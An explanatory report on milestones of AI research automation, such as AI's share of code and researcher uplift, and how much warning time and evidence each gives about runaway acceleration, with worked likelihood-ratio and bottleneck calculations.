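# Early milestones in AI research automation: warning time versus strength of evidence

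## The milestones and what they are meant to warn of

An automation milestone is an observable degree to which AI does the work of AI research and development (R&D), such as the share of a company's code written by its own AI system. Governments and AI companies watch these milestones because they may precede runaway acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster because better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. A milestone becomes a trigger when a government or company decides beforehand how it will respond to it, for example by tightening security or halting a training run.

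In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) traces to Good the idea now called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which an AI model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Nobody has such a model yet, but the leading companies have AI that does a large and growing part of the work of building new models.

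### How AI research works, and what AI does in it

AI models are developed in a loop. Someone has an idea, perhaps a change in how the model learns from its mistakes, and someone writes the code for it. The team runs the code as an experiment on a computing cluster (thousands of specialised chips working together), usually at small scale first because a full training run is expensive. They then test the result, decide whether to believe the tests, and pick the next idea. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next).

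AI has advanced furthest in the middle of the loop, where the goal is already fixed. With each model release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. These figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they do not mean that real training runs go 52 times faster. They are still comparable between models.

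Longer projects are also within reach. In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of having Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, had closed roughly 23% of the gap between a known floor and ceiling. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

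People still mostly choose the problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that in a typical session people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. There is some evidence that this is shifting. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But Anthropic chose these moments because the human had room to do better. On 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only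 about 20% of the time. So the models' judgment is improving, but the 64% does not show that it has overtaken the researchers'.

### From modest help to full automation

The lowest milestone is a modest coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up the writing of code). Anthropic seemed to be roughly at this milestone in August 2025, when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that they used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to understand the codebase.

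The next milestone is AI writing most of the code. Before February 2025, Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic was in the low single digits; by May 2026, according to Anthropic, it was over 80%. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, citing the amended prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. Some of the rise from May to September may come from a change in what the company counts. The May figure covers only lines merged into production, and Anthropic's leaders had already put the share at 90% or more counting scripts and experimental code.

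The volume of code has grown even more sharply. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, Europa Press gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level. It is unlikely that engineers became over five times more useful in one quarter, and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Anthropic wrote that even the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

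A more demanding milestone is AI leading a share of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly publishing how much AI R&D AI systems perform. Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026. It collaborated with people on over 90% and did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

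The meaning of "led" depends on how Anthropic built the index, which the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 described in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned a level of automation. The scale, proposed by the research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. In February, the share that Claude led was under 1%. Such a steep rise is unlikely to be pure noise, but Claude models did the rating. The tasks that Claude leads may also be the easier ones, so a quarter of the tasks may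 not account for a quarter of the field's progress.

A higher milestone is a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not yet believe AI had made its research twice as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that by November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Anthropic's prospectus of the same month stated that the company might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The company based this judgment on its expectations of future models, not on current ones.

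At the top is full automation, in which AI designs and trains its successors with no human contribution. No company has reported reaching it.

The order is rough, because a company's progress could double while people still lead most of its projects. If the 26% figure and METR's estimate are both about right, Anthropic is in that position now.

### The chain behind a warning

A large code share matters as the start of a chain of expected effects, and a warning based on it is sound only if every link holds. Coding uplift is supposed to produce researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, including coding. Researcher uplift is supposed to produce an overall speedup, the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI capability progress as a whole, with computing power counted as a separate input. The overall speedup is then supposed to compound, with each improvement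 in AI making the next one come sooner.

Even the effect of AI on coding productivity is hard to infer from the share of code it writes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a guess that AI writing 90% of the code would raise engineers' productivity by a factor of much less than 10, and probably less than 2, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code. The same reasoning applies to any count of lines, since when code takes little effort to produce, people write code they would once have skipped.

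Coding uplift is larger than researcher uplift because researchers do more than write code. If an engineer spends two days of a five-day week writing code and AI cuts that time to zero, the same work takes three days. Even the largest coding uplift therefore makes this engineer only about 1.7 times as fast. New tasks can reduce the gain further. At Anthropic, the extra code has made human code review a bottleneck (an input or task that AI has not sped up and that limits the gain from those it has).

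The best-known figure for researcher uplift is much higher than 1.7. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate such gains.

People who accept the same survey result can disagree about whether it is alarming, because they disagree about how much a given researcher uplift would speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean about 40 times and rejects it, guessing that overall progress would double once researchers worked about 5 times faster.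 Neither number comes from an experiment. A true uplift of 4 would put Anthropic close to a doubling by Redwood's guess, but nowhere near one by Anthropic's own estimate.

A visible rise in the pace of progress does not prove that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, when Claude wrote at most a small fraction of Anthropic's code. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

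The last link, from overall speedup to compounding, separates a faster industry from a runaway one. Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress. If the factor stays at 2, every stretch of progress that used to take a year takes six months. If each stretch instead raises the factor by 50%, the first six months look identical, but the next stretch takes four months and the one after that takes less than three.

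A person can find every step in the chain plausible and still doubt the conclusion, because the uncertainty compounds. If each of the three steps after coding uplift had a 70% chance of holding, given that the one before it held, the whole chain would have about a 34% chance of holding. The 70% figure is invented, and the real probabilities could be higher or lower.

The chain can also give false reassurance. The share of code written by AI cannot pass 100%, so once a company reaches 90%, that measure can barely rise, whatever happens next. Better ideas from AI could speed up research without changing the code share at all. Tests of AI capabilities might fill the gap, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

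### Canaries and tripwires

The idea of warning milestones comes from two lines of work. One is *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a paper that proposed a method for finding early warning signs of transformative AI and applied it to high-level machine intelligence. Researchers first collect possible milestones through expert elicitation, a structured way of questioning specialists. The experts then jointly draw a causal map of which advances make others possible. A milestone that underpins several others is a "canary", named after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. A canary found this way is something like a prerequisite, so its value as evidence is uneven. Many of the routes to the feared outcome are closed until it arrives, but its arrival doesn't guarantee that anyone will reach the end of them.

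*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) starts from how AI companies would respond to a dangerous capability. Companies had begun to make if-then commitments, under which a model with a certain capability must have certain protections in place, and the company will delay development or deployment if necessary to ensure this. The capability that triggers the commitment is the tripwire. Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to rest on a plausible account of how harm would come about, to carry very high potential damage (for instance, a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion), to be something that might emerge fairly soon, and to need protections that are hard to put in place. Quick and cheap protections need no tripwire, because a company can adopt them as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. One of the six tripwires he sketched was the ability to automate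 AI R&D or dramatically accelerate it.

Karnofsky also asked for matching tests, which he called limit evals. These are the hardest evaluations of a capability that anyone could, in principle, run and use for key decisions. They would be difficult and costly, so he also wanted them to guide the design of cheaper, more practical tests. If a model fails an easier test that it would need to pass before reaching the tripwire capability, it very probably lacks that capability, but passing is much weaker evidence that it has it.

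A tripwire is a milestone close to the danger, so crossing it is strong evidence, but the protections needed at that point may take years to prepare. A canary comes early enough to leave time for preparation, but it is weaker evidence because it can also appear in futures where the danger never arrives. Anthropic describes three futures that could follow from the automation it has already seen: the trend stalls, efficiency gains compound while humans still set the direction, or AI begins to build its own successors. All three begin with Claude writing most of the code, so that milestone alone doesn't show which one will follow, though Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely.

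How much an early milestone should change the estimated probability of runaway acceleration depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the milestone is if runaway acceleration is coming with how probable it is if it is not. If the milestone should change the estimate only a little, a government still has to choose between waiting for stronger evidence, which may leave no time to use it, and acting on weak evidence, which risks a false alarm, where a response is triggered but runaway acceleration does not follow.

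## Lead time and diagnostic value

A milestone's lead time is how much time remains to act once it is reached. Its diagnostic value is how much reaching it should change the estimated probability of runaway acceleration. A milestone can have plenty of one and almost none of the other, so a government choosing a trigger for action has to estimate both.

### Lead time

Lead time is the calendar time between observing a milestone and the start of runaway acceleration. If progress levels off instead, there is no lead time, so a claim that a milestone gives two years of lead time is conditional on runaway acceleration occurring.

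Lead time also varies among the futures in which runaway acceleration occurs, so its average can mislead. Suppose a milestone comes six months before runaway acceleration in half of these futures and five and a half years before it in the other half. The average lead time is three years, but a protection that takes two years to build would be late in half of them. The useful figure for planning a response is the share of runaway futures in which the lead time is longer than the response takes.

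Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a formula that helps explain why this distribution is hard to narrow. In the models he studies, the speed at which AI capability grows depends on its current level. To find how long AI takes to rise from one level to another, he divides each small gain by the speed of growth at that point and adds up the results. The total depends on speeds at levels AI has not reached when the milestone appears, which nobody can measure yet. If growth stops before the higher level, AI never reaches it and the sum has no finite value.

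Experts disagree widely about these speeds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), compares views on how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. Some think years of progress could fit into months or weeks. Others expect the path to far superhuman AI to take years, and a third group thinks it could take a decade or more even after AI has fully automated research. The same disagreements affect lead time, which is a different interval because it ends when runaway acceleration starts.

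The length of a lead time also depends on what counts as the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition yet. Their model begins at full automation and depends on the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because growth in AI research labour then outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and fades if r is below 1. With the average of the estimates they use, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a first doubling of 4.5 months, the pace of progress is ten times higher after about 17 months. The same equation implies that the pace doubles after about nine and a half months. Two people who agree on everything else could therefore differ by that much about the lead time of every milestone,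 if one dates the start to full automation and the other to a doubled pace.

Lead time begins when someone who can act observes the milestone, which may be well after it happens. Companies see their own data first, so the same milestone can give a company more lead time than it gives a government.

Forecasts of the gap between two milestones are uncertain too. In July, METR (2026) published a guess that AI would double overall progress once researcher uplift reached about 3.5, which could happen in "the next year or so". If Redwood Research's guess of about 5 is more accurate, the doubling would come later.

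### Diagnostic value

A milestone's diagnostic value is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the milestone if runaway acceleration is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if not. A ratio of 1 means the milestone is no evidence either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, is simplest when written in terms of odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

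Odds after seeing the milestone = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers in the following example are invented. Before any milestone in the table has occurred, a government puts the probability of runaway acceleration within ten years at 20%. It then estimates how likely it is to see each milestone within five years if runaway acceleration is coming, and how likely if it is not.

| Milestone | Probability if runaway acceleration is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate if the milestone appears | New estimate if it does not |
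|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest coding uplift | 0.98 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 22% | 3% |
| AI leading most research | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 47% | 3% |
| Sustained doubling of progress | 0.80 | 0.08 | 10 | 71% | 5% |

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. For modest coding uplift, multiplying 0.25 by 1.15 gives odds of 0.29, which is a probability of 22%. Each of the other rows also starts from 20% and uses the same method.

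Modest coding uplift barely changes the estimate because it happens in almost every future, including those where bottlenecks or a plateau follow. It is close to a necessary step towards runaway acceleration, but even proof that every runaway future includes it would raise the ratio only to 1 divided by 0.85, or 1.18, and the estimate to about 23%. For a more diagnostic milestone, the government would need a version that is rarer in futures without runaway acceleration.

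The absence of modest coding uplift is much stronger evidence than its presence. If five years pass without it, the estimated probability of a runaway falls from 20% to 3%, because only 2% of runaway futures include such a five-year gap, compared with 15% of other futures. This result depends on coding uplift being a nearly indispensable step toward a runaway. If 10% of runaway futures could go five years without it, its absence would lower the estimate only to 14%. The government also has to be sure that the milestone is absent, since a company may be using a model internally that nobody outside has seen, which would make a lack of public evidence falsely reassuring.

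The starting estimate also matters. A government that began at 8% would reach only 47% after a sustained doubling of progress, the milestone with the highest ratio in the table. That ratio is sensitive to the probability of a sustained doubling in futures without runaway acceleration, which is small and hard to estimate. If that probability is 16% rather than 8%, the government that began at 20% would end at 56% rather than 71%.

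Updating on coding uplift also risks counting the same evidence twice. AI companies already had modest coding uplift by 2025, so anyone who forms an estimate today has probably taken it into account. A 20% estimate should therefore rise to 22% only if it was made before the uplift appeared.

### Forecasters' own estimates

A small pilot survey comes close to measuring diagnostic value. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on general forecasting questions. The participants estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in a two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both physical computing power and better algorithms. Algorithmic improvements are measured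 by how much more computing the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The participants then estimated the same probability assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, respectively. If each group's medians were one person's estimates, the implied likelihood ratio would be about 1.03 for the experts and 2.5 for the superforecasters. The milestone therefore had almost no diagnostic value for the experts but a good deal for the superforecasters, perhaps because the experts already expected it.

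As with modest coding uplift, both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of roughly day-long research engineering tasks, because many of them expected this by 2027 anyway. However, the sample was tiny, and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. A threefold acceleration is also not quite the same as runaway acceleration, because it could still level off.

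### Why the ratios cannot be multiplied

The three milestones in the table tend to occur together whether or not runaway acceleration is coming, because better models drive all of them. If the government eventually sees all three, multiplying their ratios would therefore be incorrect. That calculation gives 1.15 × 3.6 × 10, or about 41, and an estimate of 91%, but it assumes that the milestones are independent given whether runaway acceleration is coming.

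In the extreme case, progress never doubles unless AI already leads most research, and AI never leads most research without modest coding uplift. A sustained doubling then implies the other two milestones, so seeing all three provides the same evidence as seeing the doubling alone. The ratio is 10 and the estimate is 71%.

The government can still update one milestone at a time, as long as it asks how likely the next one is given those it has already seen. In this extreme case, progress doubles in 89% of the runaway futures where AI leads most research (0.80 divided by 0.90), and in 32% of the other futures where AI leads most research (0.08 divided by 0.25). Dividing 89% by 32% gives an additional ratio of 2.8, which raises the estimate from 47% to 71%, the same answer as before.

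Real milestones are less tightly connected than this, since progress could double while people still lead most projects. The correct combined ratio could then be higher than 10, but multiplying the separate ratios would not give it. The same problem applies to several measurements from one company. If the share of code written by AI, the share of tasks led by AI and the researchers' own estimates all rise after one new model is released, the three increases are partly the same evidence.

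### The trade-off between time and evidence

The idea that early milestones leave time but say little, while late ones say more and leave little time, rests on four premises:

1. Nearly every runaway future includes the early milestones.
2. Many other futures include them too.
3. The other futures are more likely to stop before the later milestones.
4. Later milestones leave less time before runaway acceleration starts.

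If these all hold, lead time falls as diagnostic value rises. They are all plausible, but each has exceptions.

People who expect gradual change argue that runaway futures would include the early milestones. As Sarma and colleagues describe this view, AI will accelerate AI development slightly before it does so modestly, and modestly before it does so dramatically. People who expect rapid change could accept this order and still doubt that it would provide useful warning, because the small steps might pass quickly inside a company without anyone outside observing them in time.

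The best supported of the four claims is that the early milestones also occur in other futures. Ord points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve, which later levels off, can look almost exactly like exponential growth, and that explosive growth could level off in the same way. According to Sarma and colleagues, rising automation may just be the next step the field needs to keep up its current pace, in which case it would not indicate faster progress.

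The third premise, that other futures are more likely than runaway futures to stop along the way, does not follow from the order of the milestones. If both kinds of future were equally likely to go from AI leading most research to a doubling of progress, the doubling would add nothing to the evidence. It adds something in the example only because the invented probabilities of taking that step are 89% for runaway futures and 32% for the others.

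A late signal can also be ambiguous. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, looked at the company's figures on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The estimated speedup depends on which model is chosen as the break in the trend. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the break comes at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, if it comes at the next model, Opus 4.6. We can't tell from either estimate whether the faster growth will last.

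Later milestones leave less warning time within any single future, provided that they come in the expected order. This may not be true of the measurements people use. If a company reports an early milestone a year after it happens and a later one immediately, the government could learn of both at the same time.

The most important exception is an indicator that is both early and telling. Chan, Winter and colleagues distinguish data on whether an intelligence explosion is likely from data on whether one has begun. The share of research done by AI mainly bears on the second question. Data on the first would include better estimates of r and of how far computing power limits research. They report that the limited data available suggest improvements in AI software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow. Nobody knows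 whether they do, but a company could investigate this now, long before AI leads most research, and a clear answer would be strong evidence.

Current estimates of r are still too uncertain to show whether progress would accelerate or fade after full automation. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which suggests acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which progress would fade. The estimates may also be biased in either direction. The historical data come from a time when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains that researchers credit to better software may have come from more computing power, which would make r look too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r look too low.

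The trade-off between warning time and strength of evidence is a tendency among the milestones that companies happen to report. It is strongest for measures of how much work AI does. Measures of what limits progress could avoid it, but they are currently much less precise.

### The CSET workshop

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI R&D with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that the participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

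The workshop concluded that it would be difficult to settle this dispute with evidence in advance, and therefore to predict an intelligence explosion or rule one out. Each group had assumptions that let it explain away contrary evidence. For example, someone who expects slow progress might point out that models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expects fast progress could reply that the models just need better software tools. Someone who expects fast progress might also point to the growing share of tasks that AI can do, and a sceptic could answer that these tasks are unusually easy to specify and check. On that view, automating the easy tasks rapidly only brings the field to the next obstacle sooner.

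Toner and colleagues describe four ways that automation could develop. In an explosion, AI takes over more of the work, and the boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to 10 times, then 100 times and beyond. In a fizzle, AI also takes over more of the work, but the results are not good enough to drive further compounding. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the speed of the whole process. In an expanding pie, research keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, although progress may still be very fast. All four begin with rising automation, so observing it does little to distinguish them.

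The futures without an explosion also differ from one another, which helps explain why two people can draw different conclusions from the same milestone. In the example above, a sustained doubling of progress had a probability of 0.08 without runaway acceleration. That figure could be the average of 0.02 in a fizzle, 0.02 under Amdahl's law and 0.20 in an expanding pie. Someone who thinks an expanding pie is the only realistic alternative to an explosion would use 0.20. The likelihood ratio would then be 4, not 10, and the estimate would rise from 20% to 50%, not 71%. These numbers are also invented. Both people could accept the measurement and reason correctly, but to agree they would also need evidence about what the alternatives to an explosion look like.

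The workshop's report arranges AI R&D tasks on a ladder, from engineering through running experiments and having ideas up to strategy and leadership. Full automation requires reaching the top of the ladder, but there may be little data on progress there until shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs. They suggest tracking how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next, which might give some idea of when it will reach the top.

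The workshop's conclusion comes from a discussion among experts, so it should carry less weight than a test result would. The 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute is evidence against it. When participants in the pilot assumed that AI could outperform people on month-long projects, the gap between the two groups fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5. But they were predicting how they would respond to hypothetical evidence. When real evidence arrives, they may find reasons to discount it, as the people at the workshop did.

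Experimental evidence has narrowed a dispute in at least one neighbouring field. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work in biology. After forecasters saw the results and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk converged notably. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the trial, because people may also move towards the group after seeing others' predictions. The trial was also randomised, which makes it easier to interpret than a company's statistics on its own use of AI.

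Another year of data has not settled the matter for AI R&D. METR (2026) summarised a paper in which two of its researchers and seven other economists considered several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain part of their model was the extent to which better AI models would speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

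The workshop's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible, that it justified preparing now, and that better indicators would be valuable.

### Metrics that might separate the futures

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and independent researchers could track. Most of the authors were at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They designed the metrics to follow automation, progress and human oversight, and some could do that well but still make poor early warnings. To serve as a trigger, a metric would have to differ between futures with and without runaway acceleration while there was still time to act.

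The **capital share of research spending** is the cost of computing as a percentage of everything a company spends on AI R&D. It should rise as AI does work that people used to do. However, it would probably rise early whether or not the gains compound, because replacing labour with computing saves money in both cases. It can also rise without any automation. If a company spends $4 on computing for every $1 on everything else, the share is 80%. Doubling the computing budget to train larger models raises it to 89%, even if people's work doesn't change. The early likelihood ratio is therefore probably close to 1. A share that stayed flat for years would be more informative, as evidence against extensive automation.

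**Researchers' time allocation.** Software would record how long researchers spend on activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. A METR (2026) survey in May asked people how they divide their working time, so a rougher version is already feasible. At first, the pattern would look much the same in both futures, with less time spent writing code and more spent directing and checking AI. It might start to differ while people still do much of the work. If reviewing AI output fills the week and continues to, it is probably a bottleneck. If reviewing shrinks within months, and so does whatever replaces it, AI is overcoming the bottlenecks as they appear. The change over time is therefore more diagnostic than any single reading. However, a shift in a company's priorities could produce the same pattern, and screen time doesn't measure how much thought a task takes.

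**Distribution of computing power.** This metric tracks how a company divides its computing among training, experiments, running AI for its own staff and serving customers. A growing share for internal AI would be weak evidence by itself, since companies would use more AI internally in either future. The breakdown is more valuable for estimating r, which Chan, Winter and colleagues argue requires data on how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI that does research. If the metric made those estimates precise enough to show whether r is above or below 1, it could help distinguish the two futures before full automation. It is probably the most promising of these metrics as an early warning, but also one of the hardest to obtain, because disclosing it would reveal a company's resources and strategy to competitors.

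**Number of researchers.** Changes in staff numbers are weak evidence of how far a company has automated its research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive and some activities still need people. A company on the way to runaway acceleration might therefore hire more researchers until quite late. Toner and colleagues add that if AI took over quickly, companies could sideline their researchers before hiring and firing figures changed. Rising staff numbers are thus little reassurance, and falling numbers could just mean that a company is short of money.

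Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 14 metrics measure automation that has already taken place. They also describe a case in which AI does nearly all of the research, but one activity, such as setting the overall direction, still depends on people and holds back the rest. Automating that activity could accelerate progress dramatically, but the metrics would hardly change.

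## Bottlenecks: why faster coding need not mean faster AI progress

A coding uplift of 1.5 speeds up AI progress by much less than 1.5, because coding is only part of researchers' work and AI research also depends on inputs other than researchers. On one set of rough assumptions, the overall speedup is about 1.1.

### The rest of the working week

Part of the loss follows from Amdahl's law. Applied to a researcher, it gives:

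Researcher uplift = 1 ÷ (share of time on other work + share of time on coding ÷ coding uplift)

Suppose coding takes half of a 40-hour week. A coding uplift of 1.5 cuts those 20 hours to about 13, so the same work takes a little over 33 hours and the researcher uplift is 1.2. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the other 20 hours would remain, so faster coding alone cannot raise the researcher uplift above 2.

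Researcher uplift depends heavily on the share of time spent coding. If that share is 30%, the same coding uplift gives a researcher uplift of 1.1, with a ceiling of 1.4; at 70%, it gives 1.3, with a ceiling of 3.3. Nobody has published good data on the share at AI companies. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses 50% because it is roughly the median of the values people tell him are reasonable.

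Amdahl's law assumes that the other work stays as slow as before, which is only partly true. When human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, the company began having Claude also check every proposed change. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. But new bottlenecks also appear. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

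The law also makes late automation much more valuable than early automation. If AI did the first 5% of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher would be 1.05 times as fast. Going from 90% to 95% would raise the speedup from 10 times to 20 times.

### Researchers and computing power

The next loss occurs because researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments need computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a rough rule for combining the two:

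Pace of algorithmic progress = researcher uplift^0.55 × increase in computing power^0.45

If researchers work twice as fast and have twice the computing power, the pace of algorithmic progress doubles. If only the researchers speed up, it rises less. With a researcher uplift of 1.2 and no extra computing power, it rises by a factor of 1.11. Greenblatt attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which don't grow faster when researchers work faster. This reduces the overall speedup to 1.07. Even instantaneous coding, with its researcher uplift of 2, would give an overall speedup of only about 1.3.

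The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment, not measurements. He considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, with the remainder as the exponent for computing power. A researcher uplift of 4 gives an overall speedup of 1.75 with his preferred exponent, and between 1.3 and 2.1 across that range.

Economists call a formula like this a production function, because it calculates output from inputs. Greenblatt's rule is a Cobb-Douglas function, the most common type. An exponent of 0.55 means 1% more labour raises output by about 0.55%, however much labour there is already, so more labour always helps, even if computing power never grows.

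A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for tighter limits. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. Kwa's examples are butter and margarine, which are substitutes, and left and right shoes, which are complements because extra left shoes are useless without matching right ones. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, and an elasticity of exactly 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and the one that stays fixed puts a ceiling on output.

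The same functions can describe a single researcher, with coding and other work as the two inputs. Amdahl's law is the case where the elasticity is 0. The table shows the researcher uplift at different elasticities, using Kwa's version of the formula and assuming that coding originally took half of the researcher's time.

| Coding uplift | Elasticity 0 (Amdahl's law) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Elasticity 2 |
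|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

At a coding uplift of 1.5, the elasticity hardly affects the overall speedup. A company could therefore measure its early gains almost perfectly and still not know whether its overall speedup would level off at 2 or keep growing without limit. The difference becomes obvious only once coding is many times faster.

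### Eight times as much code

In July 2026, Kwa used these functions to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person implies for researcher uplift. That figure measures code output, which differs from coding uplift because output also depends on how much time people spend coding.

With a Cobb-Douglas function, researchers keep spending half their time on code, so eight times the output means a coding uplift of 8. The researcher uplift is 8 to the power 0.5, or 2.83. Kwa assumed that AI helped only with code.

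The researcher uplift barely changes with the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.5, researchers respond to faster coding by moving to the work that now holds them back, and coding falls to 17% of their time. Producing eight times the code would then require coding to be 23 times faster, and the researcher uplift would be 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, researchers spend 83% of their time coding, coding needs to be only 4.8 times faster, and the researcher uplift is 2.91. An elasticity of 0 is incompatible with an eightfold increase, because researchers who need code and other work in fixed proportions could at most double their code output. So if the new code is as valuable as the old, Anthropic's figure is evidence against the strictest form of Amdahl's law.

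This stability is partly luck, because the effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8. Anthropic's later figure of more than 45 times is a much poorer guide, because under Kwa's equations a 45-fold increase gives a researcher uplift of 3.7 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 12 if it is 2.

Using Greenblatt's exponents, Kwa then calculated that a researcher uplift of 2.83 gives a speedup of 1.77, and that a speedup of 2 requires an uplift of about 3.5, which is where METR's July guess came from. However, Kwa left out Greenblatt's deduction for larger training runs. Including it lowers the overall speedup to about 1.5 and raises the uplift needed for a speedup of 2 to 5.3. This explains most of the gap between METR's guess and Redwood Research's. Kwa and Greenblatt agree on how researchers and computing power combine, but Greenblatt also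 counts the part of AI progress that faster researchers don't affect.

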